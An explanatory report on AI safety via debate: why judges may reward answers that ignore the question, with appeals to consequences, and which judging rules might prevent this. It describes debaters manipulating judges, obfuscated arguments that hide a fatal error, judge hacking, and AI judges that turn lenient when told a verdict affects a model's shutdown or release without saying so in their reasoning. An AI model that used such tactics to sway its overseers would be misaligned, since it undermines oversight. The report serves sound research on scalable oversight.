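# Why judging debates on truth drifts into appeals to the judge's values and to consequences, and whether rules can prevent it

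## What is the judge of an AI debate asked to decide?

AI safety via debate is a method for training and overseeing artificial intelligence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for answers to a question. A judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict on which debater won, and the winner receives a reward. The judge can be a person or, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes, a weaker model that people trust.

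Developers train many AI systems on human feedback. People rate what a system did, and training makes the approved behaviour more common. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates that people held at OpenAI in 2019, compares the situation to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The layperson will get lazy and incorrect physics. Debate is meant to address this by adding a second physicist, just as good as the first, who is paid for finding the first one's mistakes. Researchers call the general problem of supervising systems that know or can do more than their supervisors scalable oversight, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still treats debate as one of the main approaches to it.

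### How the game works

In the simplest version, the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

A single model trains by self-play, as the strongest Go programs do. It argues both sides of the debate, so each side always faces an equally strong opponent.

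Suppose a traveller asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the traveller's mind. The traveller doesn't hear every consideration about Alaska and Bali, let alone about every other destination. But if both debaters pick their strongest lines of argument, the single line the traveller hears is evidence about the lines the debaters didn't pursue.

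Irving and colleagues make this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Let H be a quick procedure that reads a finished debate and returns 1 if Alice should win and 0 if Bob should. When each side makes one statement, Alice can win on question q exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when Alice has some statement x that survives every reply y open to Bob. More turns add more of these alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, then best play by both sides can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. The judge does none of the hard work and only has to run H.

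For example, suppose Alice overstates how many primes there are below a million. She must also give a count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half, and at least one of the two must be false. Bob names a false one, and Alice must then split that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If Alice had given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no false count to name.

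The hope for debate is that ordinary arguments behave like this one. Irving and colleagues claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they rightly call an empirical matter. The theorem guarantees that for each problem in the class there is some H with which debate works, but it also assumes a judge who applies that H and cares about nothing else. The one experiment in the 2018 paper had such a judge, an image classifier that guesses handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six random pixels, it got 59.4% of the digits right. When an honest and a dishonest debater committed to their answers and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The classifier can misread pixels, but debaters can't sway it with arguments about the consequences of its verdict.

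When people are the judges, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to answer questions about short stories they had not read, using what human advisers told them and a few quotations. In consultancies, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. So an opponent helps, at least on questions like these, where the story settles the answer and the result has little practical consequence.

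### "The most useful true thing"

A human judge needs a substitute for H, and Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction in plain English, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

If the instruction asked only for true statements, a debater could answer every question with an irrelevant one, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The word "useful" keeps the answers relevant, but a judge can't rank two true statements by their usefulness without some view of what is worth having. The 2018 examples, including the vacation and "Should we interview Eve?", already depend on such a view. The debaters argue the question about Eve with her résumé in front of them, and the answer depends on what the employer is looking for as well as on her past work.

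Later versions kept this two-part standard. Under Barnes and colleagues' final rules, the judge decides whether a claim with an objection attached is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which every answer lies at some distance from the truth. For many questions the distance is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. For "Which restaurant should I go to?" they suggest it could measure how dissatisfied the diner would be, in which case the diner's preferences are part of what makes an answer true. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) likewise gives both "rain falls from clouds" and "many people dislike rain" as possible "better" statements for an AI system to make, and concludes that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values when building such systems.

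Some recent experiments give the judge a narrower instruction. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model by debate on competition-style mathematics problems and told the AI judge that its decision depended "solely" on whether the final answer was correct. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the judge has to name the culprit in a detective story. Neither instruction lets the judge decide on usefulness. But both tasks have an answer key, and the people who work on debate want it mainly for tasks without one, including some that a judge can't decide without considering values. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight, and *AI safety via debate* (2018) lists experiments on value judgement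 as future work.

### A verdict does two jobs

In Kovařík and Carey's model, a debate ends in two separate steps. The debaters receive their scores, and the higher-scoring debater's answer becomes the outcome. A single ruling by the judge settles both, so the judge rewards one way of behaving over another while selecting an answer to the question.

Kenton and colleagues had the judge rule on each debate eight times, independently, and rewarded each debater with its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. Training then made the model more likely to debate in the ways that had received more reward, so the judge's verdicts shaped how the debaters behaved in later debates.

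During training, a verdict matters far more for its effect on the model than for the answer it selects. Irving and colleagues point out that once training is over, the system can state its answer without a debate. The debates exist to produce a system whose answers can be trusted. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers already had the answer to every problem, so the verdicts had no practical use except to shape the model. A mistaken verdict therefore has effects beyond one wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one merely withholds a reward.

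A judge who knows that verdicts train the debaters has to consider both which answer is correct and what behaviour to encourage. These considerations usually favour the same verdict, since the behaviour everyone wants is giving correct answers, but they can conflict. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish a debater whom the opponent has caught misleading them, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. That is probably sensible, but it asks judges to rule for the sake of the training signal, and once a judge accepts one reason of that type, a debater can offer others.

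### Three ways for consequences to come in

Not every mention of consequences is a distraction. Take a compound that farmers spray on their crops.

The question itself may be about consequences. "Would a ban on this compound prevent more deaths than it caused?" has a correct answer, even if it is hard to find, and a debater who talks about deaths is addressing the question. Kovařík and Carey's example of which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial is also about consequences, although there the judge needs a view of what counts as a benefit as well.

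The question may also be one of plain fact, such as "Is the compound toxic?", with consequences determining how much proof the judge should require. The evidence will be imperfect, and some mistakes are worse than others. A blog post on the philosopher Heather Douglas, *science epistemology and values*, contrasts a substance that may be toxic to plants with one that may be toxic to children. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) uses studies of dioxin to argue that scientists must weigh the consequences of error wherever an error would do damage outside science. High stakes change the amount of proof required, by an amount that a formula can give, but the evidence must still meet that standard.

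Finally, a debater can appeal to the consequences of the verdict itself. They might tell the judge to rule that the compound is toxic because that verdict will train future systems to be careful about chemicals, which will save lives. An appeal to the judge's values is similar but doesn't have to predict anything. A debater might say, "You have always put children's safety first, so you owe this side your vote." *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, an essay about what very capable debaters would do, gives an extreme example. The judge asks what 2 + 2 is, and Alice says 4. Bob ignores the sum, describes a plan for reducing the risk of human extinction, and argues that rewarding answers like his is best for the world. This is a question-ignoring answer, one that offers the judge something they may value more than a reply.

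The difference between these shows when there is no evidence that the compound is toxic. A lower standard of proof then doesn't help the debater who says it is, but the argument that a verdict of "toxic" would make future systems careful is as strong as before. Douglas makes much the same distinction within science. As *Science and Values* summarizes it, values have an indirect role when they determine how much the uncertainty in the evidence matters, and a direct role when they "act as reasons in themselves to accept a claim". A debater who appeals to the verdict's consequences, or to the judge's values, is asking the judge to give values the direct role. The rest of this report is about those two appeals.

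These appeals also differ from ordinary rhetorical tricks, such as burying the judge in text or jargon. Such tricks do work on AI judges. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, which had no length limit, the critic's objections kept getting longer until it was winning on almost every problem, so the researchers capped its word count. When they trained a model without a critic, it learned to defend a faulty shortcut by emphatically insisting that it was right, and the judge accepted the wrong answer. This is judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

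A trick of this kind works by distorting the judge's estimate of which answer is correct. An opponent can correct the estimate by showing that the long objection contains no error, and a judge who sees this will want to change the vote. An appeal to the verdict's consequences doesn't change that estimate. The judge in the 2 + 2 debate already knows that the answer is 4, so Alice gains little by repeating it. The method relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell, but Bob may not have said anything false, since the plan may be a good one and rewarding it might do some good.

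## Why would a judge who wants good outcomes stop ruling on the question?

The 2 + 2 debate comes from Joe Collman's essay *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, which LessWrong dates to 27 January 2021. Collman set out to decide what instructions a judge should have, but concluded that this was the wrong place to start, because what matters is what the judge will actually do. If the debaters are good enough, that depends on what they can persuade the judge to do, and the instructions may have little influence.

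The argument is about human judges who are consequentialists, meaning they choose between actions by comparing their consequences. Collman was more than 99% confident that such judges cause a problem when both debaters play as well as possible, and 70% confident that, in practice, the problem has no trivial fix and nobody can safely ignore it.

### Five steps away from the question

The argument runs as follows.

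1. Whatever the instructions are, the judge is really deciding which verdict would be best for the world.
2. When enough is at stake, the judge acts on that and sets the instructions aside.
3. When the debaters are extremely capable, a great deal is always at stake, because they know things that it would be hugely valuable for people to hear soon.
4. The most valuable thing a debater could say usually has nothing to do with the question.
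5. The judge has a reason to reward the debater who says it, and not just to listen, because the reward makes similar answers more likely in future.

If all five hold, the judge votes for a question-ignoring answer.

In the 2 + 2 debate, the judge's instructions are to pick the response that best answers the question, which is plainly Alice's. A vote for Alice makes the system slightly more likely to answer arithmetic questions, which it could already do, while a vote for Bob makes it slightly more likely to offer plans for preventing human extinction. A judge who compares these effects and believes Bob's plan is sound will vote for Bob.

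Bob could have said "4, and by the way, here is a plan." Answering the sum would take only one character, but Collman assumes that answers have a maximum length of k bits, so even that leaves less room for the plan. The judge is then choosing which k bits it would be best to reward. The question matters only because it saves space, by letting Bob write "4" instead of "2 + 2 = 4". The competition for space is more serious when the answer is long. Irving and colleagues imagine a request for a hundred-page summary of how effective quantitative easing has been, and a debater who wrote it in full would have no room left for anything else.

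The judge may not have to break a rule to stop ruling on the question. An instruction to reward "the most useful true thing" keeps the debaters on the subject only while a direct answer is the most useful thing they can offer. If Bob can say something true that is more useful but doesn't answer the question, a judge who follows the instruction will favour Bob.

In the comments under the essay, Collman gives a less exotic example. The judge, the debaters and the people who ask the questions are all in a building that is on fire, about to fall off a cliff and at high risk of an elephant stampede, but nobody has noticed, or nobody is paying attention. The question is "What time should we have lunch?" This time Alice ignores the question. She answers that there is a fire, and convinces the judge of this and the other dangers. Bob answers that one o'clock would be best. Collman thinks a judge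 who would vote for Bob is very rare and may not exist. Behaviour like Alice's might save everyone in the building, so the judge wants more of it.

This is a good argument for the second step. The first step doesn't have to be true of every judge all the time. It only requires that a judge who normally follows the rules would break them if the stakes were high enough, and almost everyone would. But the fire is an easier case than 2 + 2. "There's a fire" corrects the question's false assumption that everyone will still be around for lunch, so it is arguably the better answer to the question as well, whereas human extinction doesn't change what 2 + 2 is. The judge can also look for smoke, but must partly take Bob's plan for the world on trust.

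### How sure does the judge have to be?

A small calculation shows how little trust might be enough. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and doesn't come from Collman. Let p be the judge's credence, or degree of belief, that rewarding the off-question answer will do the good that the debater promises. Let B be the size of that good, and R the value the judge places on keeping to the rule. The judge abandons the rule when

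p × B > R.

Suppose that R is 50 and B is 10,000, in whatever units the judge uses to compare outcomes. Then 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005, so any credence above 0.5% is enough. The judge can be 99% sure that the promise is empty and still vote for it. The required credence falls as the promise grows:

| Promised good (B) | Credence the judge must exceed when R = 50 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
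| 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

The formula leaves out two reasons the rule might hold even though the debater decides what to promise. One is that p should fall as B rises. If a promise ten times as large is only a tenth as believable, p × B stays the same and the debater gains nothing by exaggerating.

The other is that rewarding a bad plan may do harm. Call that harm H. The judge should then abandon the rule only when

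p × B − (1 − p) × H > R.

With H also at 10,000, the required credence is 10,050 ÷ 20,000, or just over 50%. So a judge who thinks a false promise does no harm will stop ruling on the question at a credence of half a percent, while one who thinks it could do as much harm as a true one does good has to be more than half convinced. To win over the second judge, a debater has to make a persuasive case that the plan is good, not just raise the possibility of something wonderful. Collman has in mind debaters who could do that, but they would have to be much more capable than those who could sway the first judge.

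### The judge has already heard the plan

B is not the value of Bob's plan, because the judge can use both answers, whichever one wins. They can vote for "4" and still write down the plan and act on it. A commenter who raised this objection was inclined to call "4" the correct answer while being very interested in the other one.

Collman accepts this. The reply depends entirely on the fifth step, the training signal, in which the judge votes for Bob to encourage debaters to offer such information in future. So B includes only the extra good that this verdict produces through later answers, and the comparison excludes the plan itself.

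B is small because one verdict among many thousands in a training run changes the debaters very little. This doesn't defeat the argument, because the damage that one broken rule does to training is small for the same reason, and dividing both by 100,000 doesn't change which is larger. But any reluctance the judge feels about breaking an instruction they agreed to follow does not shrink. A judge who feels that reluctance in every debate, apart from any effects on training, is much harder to persuade than Collman's consequentialist.

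Another commenter wondered whether the judge would need unusual views about rational choice to care about the signal. They compared the situation to a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills some boxes with money according to what it expects the player to choose. If the argument depended on such reasoning, developers could pick judges who don't reason that way. Collman answered that the argument doesn't depend on it, because rewards change behaviour in the ordinary way, and a debater can point this out if the judge hasn't thought of it. The commenter had been imagining debaters whose training was over, and agreed that the argument works while training continues, which is when most debates take place.

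The two disagreed mildly about what would happen after training. The commenter suspected that debaters trained by such a judge would keep ignoring questions even with no reward left to influence. Collman expected them to go back to answering, as long as they knew that training had stopped and had been winning only with arguments about the training signal. Neither had evidence, and Collman's prediction assumes that the debaters would rethink their tactics when circumstances changed. They might well keep using a tactic that training had reinforced thousands of times, even after the reason for it was gone.

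The training signal gives the judge, but not the debaters, a reason to connect debates. Irving and colleagues considered whether debaters could gain by planning across several debates, and argued that they couldn't, because the game is zero-sum and a debater does at least as well by treating each debate as separate. But this assumes that the judge also rules on each debate separately. The judge isn't a player in the zero-sum game, so the argument doesn't rule out a judge who votes with future debates in mind.

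### Why not ask for it later?

Collman raises another objection in the essay. If the debaters know something important, people can get it out of them later by asking the right question. A delay of a few hours or weeks seems acceptable if it means the system does as it is told.

A very capable debater could tell the judge that waiting loses vast numbers of potential lives, and Collman thinks this would be true. By Collman's very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two more stars permanently out of reach every second, and with them at least 10<sup>20</sup> potential lives. The risk of extinction makes delay even worse. Each second without reducing that risk loses the equivalent of a thousand stars on a wildly optimistic view, and nearer ten million by Collman's own guess.

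The argument only persuades judges who count it as a loss when people never come to exist, and many people don't. It also partly misses the objection, because the judge already has Bob's plan, so a vote for Alice delays only a slight change in how the debaters behave. If people want a steady supply of such plans, they can make the next question "What is the most useful thing you could tell us?" An answer like Bob's would then address the question directly, and the judge could reward it without breaking any rule. B is then only the advantage of sending the signal now instead of a few minutes later.

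Collman also replies that a judge may be convinced that following the procedure is the best way to reduce the risk of extinction, because it leads to a safer and more flexible system. A debater can then propose an improvement to the procedure, which will still look more valuable than a direct answer to the question. This is true, but people can also ask about improvements to the procedure, so the third step seems to apply only if nobody ever asks the debaters an open question. Even if capable debaters always have something important to say, rewarding them for saying it in this particular debate may not be important.

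Whether the fourth step holds depends on the question. It almost certainly holds for trivial questions, and Collman describes how a debater might exploit that. The debater could concede that training should favour direct answers to important questions, then point out that this question isn't important, so the judge loses nothing by rewarding something better. But developers wouldn't set up a debate to settle a trivial question. If the question is whether an AI system is safe to release, a correct answer may be one of the most valuable things a debater could say. The step is also weak when the judge must choose between two fixed answers, because Bob can't submit a plan.

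### Wouldn't a sensible judge see the harm?

Collman thinks it is probably bad if debates reward answers that ignore the question. Developers steer training by choosing the questions, and they lose that control once debaters stop answering the questions they are given. Developers may also have picked questions on which they expect honest answers to win, which doesn't help if the debaters talk about something else. A debater who is free to choose the subject can look for the one on which the judge is easiest to fool, which could well be a brilliant plan to save the world.

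One commenter argued that if rewarding these answers is harmful, and people can know this, then a rational judge would know it too and would decline to reward them. So either there is nothing wrong with such verdicts, or the judge has been manipulated, and the problem is the manipulation rather than the judge's wish for good outcomes.

Collman replied that a judge can know a practice is harmful in general and still believe the case in front of them is an exception. Sometimes they will be right, which makes the mistaken exceptions easier to excuse. People also can't bind themselves in advance. A judge may sincerely promise to keep to the question and then hear an argument nobody had foreseen. Collman was talking about judges who care about consequences, and never assumed that they reason perfectly.

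This answers the dilemma as an argument that a well-meaning judge is safe. But the other side can still use the commenter's point. Alice can argue that the plan is good but that rewarding it would damage training, and a judge who cares about consequences should listen. Collman finds that plausible, though more as a reason to follow the rule some of the time than always. The judge could vote for the direct answer with a probability that depends on the circumstances.

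To keep debaters answering the question, a judge only has to favor direct answers more than half the time when one debater answers and the other doesn't. Suppose the judge votes for the direct answer in 70% of those debates. Two equally good debaters who both answer win half their debates each. A debater who switches to ignoring the question wins only 30%, so training pushes both of them to answer every time. If the judge votes for the direct answer only 40% of the time, a debater who switches wins 60%, and training pushes both of them to ignore the question. The judge has to favor direct answers more than half the time in every kind of debate the debaters can tell apart, because they will learn which judges and which questions the appeal works on.

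### How good do the debaters have to be?

Collman's essay estimates that the problem could begin soon after a system becomes better than its users at deciding what they should ask next. From then on, the system will often know something more useful than a direct answer. A judge who wants good outcomes will break the rule once the gain in usefulness exceeds what the judge thinks is lost by breaking it. Collman admits that this point is vague and varies a great deal from judge to judge. The word "optimal" in the essay's title makes the problem sound more remote than it may be, because an adviser can suggest a better question long before it argues perfectly. The problem might still arise only at a level of skill that no real system will reach, or that systems will reach only after people have got all the work they need out of debate. Collman thought this unlikely and wanted at least a strong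 argument for it before relying on it.

One commenter thought that perfect debaters would attack the judge's mind as a hacker attacks a computer, and would be surprised if they produced a useful plan. The commenter thought they would more likely produce a design for a perpetual motion machine, with a long technical proof that hides a division of zero by zero. Collman agreed that debate can fail in many ways, but the argument is about a debate that works. Even if the judge hears a balanced case and comes to believe only true things, the question can still go unanswered, because deciding which answer is better is separate from deciding which answer should win.

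Collman also expected the change to be gradual. As debaters improve, they would first clarify the question, then adjust, generalize and extend it and add things to the answer, and only at the end ignore the question. A debater limited to k bits can switch them one at a time from the answer to other valuable information. One reader objected that training adjusts a model's parameters, not the bits of its answers. Collman agreed, and had only meant to show that a system could get from one behaviour to the other without a sudden change.

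In the farmers' compound example, the question is whether the compound is toxic. A debater might start by adding the dose at which it becomes harmful. Later it might mention that a more widely used compound is worse, and later still spend most of its answer on how farmers could manage without either. The first change clearly improves the answer, and a judge who looks for accurate and helpful answers ought to reward it. The second is arguable, but the judge never clearly decides to stop ruling on the question.

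Self-play makes this drift harder to notice, because each answer competes with one that has drifted about as far. The judge compares answers that differ slightly and never compares the latest answers with those from the start of training. A judge who would reject a complete non-answer nine times out of ten could still prefer the slightly less direct answer at each step toward one.

The answer can also stop affecting who wins while both debaters still give one. If Alice and Bob both say "4" and both add a plan, the better plan wins. This is harmless for a sum, but on a harder question, where the judge can't easily tell who is right, a wrong answer with an excellent plan could beat a right answer with a mediocre one. The reward then no longer favours correct answers.

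The plans may not be reliable either. At every turn, a debater can support its earlier claims or make a new one that the judge will value. Collman expects very capable debaters to support each claim only until there is another claim the judge would value more. The transcript would fill up with important claims, each with just enough support. That could be fine for ideas that people can test cheaply and safely, but some ideas only look safe to test, and neither debater would gain much by checking which.

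### Has anyone tested it?

The argument's strongest claims are that most judges would break the rule at some point, that verdicts shape later behaviour, and that a little extra usefulness wins votes. Its weakest claim is that the stakes of a single verdict are always high enough. These are claims about how judges behave, and Collman ended the essay by asking for ways to test them.

Experiments on debate have mostly ruled the problem out in advance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater was given one of two opposing statements and had to defend it to the end. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* fixed each debater's evidence and conclusion and varied only the style. Kenton and colleagues had their judge rule only on correctness and told it to ignore persuasive language. These are sensible ways to study other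 things, but a debater in the first two experiments couldn't have given Bob's answer, and a debater in the third had no reason to give it.

In later comments, in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, Collman is pessimistic about debate mainly for a different reason, which is that it doesn't seem to address failures such as scheming, in which an AI system hides aims that its developers wouldn't accept. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, replied that even a schemer has to be as convincing as it can on most inputs, because training removes any other behaviour. Roger would therefore expect to judge a technical subject better after hearing two much smarter people debate it. Roger may well be right about technical subjects, but the same pressure to be convincing would also produce answers that ignore the question if judges turned out to reward them. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah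 suggested that methods like debate could plausibly work even for superintelligent systems if powerful AI systems eventually took over as judges. The 2021 essay had also concluded that reliable answers from highly capable debaters seem to require a judge who isn't human.

However, AI judges do respond to consequences. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, although its experiment has no debaters. Three AI models each labeled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, under a neutral instruction and again with one added sentence about what the scores would lead to. The added sentence said either that low scores would get the rated model retrained, that low scores would get it shut down permanently, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

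The added sentence mostly made the judges more lenient. The largest shift was in a version of the model DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe without the sentence and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. The results for openly harmful responses were more mixed, with a few small shifts towards strictness. Some of the leniency made the judges more accurate. For one judge, the share of good responses wrongly flagged fell from 10% to 7.3%.

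So mentioning a verdict's consequences can change it, even when they have no bearing on whether the response is safe. But the judges were more lenient with a model that was about to reach millions of people, while a judge who cared about outcomes, like Collman's, would be stricter. Gupta and colleagues had predicted more strictness, and they suspect the leniency comes from a trained habit of avoiding conflict. They also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements for any reference to retraining, shutdown, release or stakes, and found none. A reader therefore couldn't tell from that reasoning why a verdict had changed, although anyone can read the argument that makes Collman's judge change sides in the debate transcript.

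## Why not simply tell the judge to pick whichever answer seems true?

In July 2020, six months before Collman's essay, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that a judge would train the debaters badly by sincerely following an instruction to hear both sides, vote for the answer more likely to be correct, and consider nothing else. This stricter instruction is an obvious remedy for Collman's problem.

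A judging rule has to make honesty the best strategy for expert debaters. It also has to reward improvement while the debaters are still bad, or they will never become experts, and a real person has to be able to follow it at both stages. The instruction to pick whichever answer seems true is easy to follow, but under it a debater who argues better than before earns nothing if the judge still finds the other answer more likely. Even catching the opponent in a falsehood may not win the debate, because a debater can say something false in defence of a correct answer.

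### A list the judge can't add

Demski's main example is a list of numbers and a judge who can add only two at a time. For the list 12, 9, 17, 12, 8, 15, 7, 11, Alice correctly says the total is 91, and Bob says it is 92.

1. Alice says the first four numbers make 50 and the last four make 41. Bob accepts the 50 but says the last four make 42.
2. Alice splits the last four into pairs that make 23 and 18. Bob accepts the 23 but says the other pair makes 19.
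3. The judge adds 7 and 11 and gets 18.

A list of 1,024 numbers would need only nine such splits. But to get from "7 + 11 = 18" to "the total is 91", the judge has to accept the 50 and the 23 without checking either. The only reason to accept them is that Bob would have objected if they were wrong.

Early in training, neither debater can add reliably, so Bob's agreement means little and Alice's partial sums are no more believable than her total. Training won't reinforce splitting the list unless it wins more votes than simply stating a total. One commenter suggested starting with debaters trained on human debates. That would help, and developers now start with language models that can already argue, but the problem returns with any kind of argument the models haven't yet learned.

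Late in training, the judge may trust the debaters too much. Suppose the second debater must give a different answer from the first. Once the first reliably picks the best answer, the judge knows that the second is probably defending a worse one and discounts its arguments. The first debater can then win without justifying its answers, and a judge who can't work out the answer alone won't notice if they get worse. Assigning answers to the debaters would stop the speaking order from hinting at which is better, and Demski agreed that this greatly reduces the problem. A moderately trusting judge might also avoid both failures, but Demski wanted to see an argument for that.

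### When sincere judging works

Kovařík and Carey analysed a sincere judge mathematically, using a simple game called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer and then reveals one feature per round, for N rounds. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly after each feature is revealed, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the resulting estimate. Kovařík and Carey assume that the debaters never lie, because the judge could check a disputed feature and punish a lie. The judge also ignores that the debaters choose which features to reveal.

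If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on no more than N, the judge reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal everything relevant. With one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if a machine passed all of a hundred tests, and the judge initially thinks each result could go either way. The honest debater needs a hundred turns to prove "yes", while the opponent can talk about something else. If the question is whether the number of passes is odd or even, the judge stays at 50% until the last result is known. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising problems that have solutions, since the honest debater must spend at least one turn explaining each solution.

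Sincere judging does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Each piece then shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. Both debaters use their strongest evidence first. Suppose the evidence for "yes" has strengths 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the evidence for "no" has strengths 4 and 1. The total is 8 − 5 = 3 in favor of "yes", so a judge who began undecided and heard all the evidence should end up about 95% sure of "yes".

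| Rounds heard | For "yes" | For "no" | Balance | Judge's belief in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 95% |

A judge who stops after two rounds will sincerely choose the wrong answer. More rounds fix this, and Kovařík and Carey show that fewer are needed when there is a known limit on how much each feature can matter. If each feature can matter half as much as the one before, and debaters reveal them one binary digit at a time, the error after N rounds is at most L ÷ 2<sup>⌊√N⌋</sup>, where L is a limit on how far the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. After sixteen rounds, the error is at most a sixteenth of L. Kovařík and Carey also suggest checking a debate by swapping the speaking order. If the swap changes the scores a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

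These results don't answer Demski, because a debater in this game can reveal that the third number is 17 but can't claim that the first four add up to 50. The judge therefore never has to trust a claim, but a debate about a list of 1,024 numbers could take 1,024 rounds. Kovařík and Carey themselves think that broader claims, which an opponent can challenge, are critical to debate's success.

Demski's later essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes the same trade-off in terms of complexity theory. If the judge weighs each claim on its merits, debate covers only problems in NP, whose answers the judge could check given the right proof. For debate to reach PSPACE, the much larger class in the original theorem, the judge has to treat claims about enormous computations as true until someone refutes them, which Demski calls "strange behavior".

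### Conventions instead of belief

Demski considered two conventions that could replace sincere judging. Under one, a claim counts as true unless the opponent refutes it, and a refutation counts unless someone refutes it. This works for the list, where the 50 and the 23 stand because Bob didn't refute them. But it favors whoever speaks last. If Bob uses the final turn to say that the 23 is wrong, nobody can reply, so his objection stands. Demski also raised the idea of ending debates at random, so that debaters can't tell when a statement is safe from attack, but some statement will still come last.

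Under the other convention, the first debater to say something the judge can recognize as false loses, and if neither does, the judge votes sincerely. This seems to train debaters to stay honest for longer and longer, but the safest way to avoid being caught is to say very little. In a mock debate that Demski wrote, the first AI says the sum is 92 and refuses to explain. The second says 91 and gives the sums of the two halves, 50 and 41. The first calls the second a liar, points out that first speakers are usually right, and wins, although 92 would be the wrong answer for the list above.

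Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied with a rule based on the length of the debate. With no steps left, the judge makes a best guess. With N + 1 steps left, a debater can challenge any statement. The debaters then debate only that statement for N steps, and the result decides the whole debate. If nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each statement could have survived a debate of N steps.

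In the list example, the judge can check the sum of two numbers with no steps left, four numbers with one step left, and eight with two. Each extra step doubles the length of the list that debate can handle. A debater gains nothing by making an assertion at the last minute, because with no steps left the judge believes only what already seems plausible. A debater also can't win by saying "92" and stopping, because a debater who justifies their answer beats one who neither justifies their own nor challenges the other's.

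This is a much better rule than either of Demski's, but Christiano conceded that its assumption is false early in training. Even later, an unchallenged statement only shows that neither debater expected to gain much by challenging it. Christiano said the open research question was how much a judge should infer from that, though this wasn't the main obstacle in practice. Christiano also expected the rule to eventually favor the answer the judge sincerely believes, because if debate works and the judge knows it, the judge will believe the winning answer.

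Barnes and colleagues relied on a similar assumption in their rules for human debaters. They told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, to accept anything both debaters agreed on, and to rule against a debater who had clearly misled them. The assumption may be false, but they argued that this doesn't affect the best strategy as long as honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They admitted that it might still be a problem for training, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives debaters no reason to become slightly less dishonest, which is also Demski's worry about early training.

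They were also fairly sure that they had told judges to infer the wrong thing from conceded objections. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. The opponent, who is well ahead, should fight that objection only if they are more likely to win the fight than to win the debate after conceding it. So a concession can be tactical, and doesn't reliably show that the objection was good.

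### When nobody can find the flaw

All these rules rely on the opponent being able to find a false claim. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often prevent this with "obfuscated arguments", which contain a fatal error that neither side can locate.

A debater who has to defend a false claim F can pick a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argue that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Splitting each claim again in a similar way gives four claims, and ten rounds of splitting give 1,024, still with only one false. The opponent knows that F is wrong but can only guess where the argument fails. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because an honest argument can be just as long, and a single error can ruin it just as easily. As far as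 Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build a convincing argument of this kind for every physics question they had studied.

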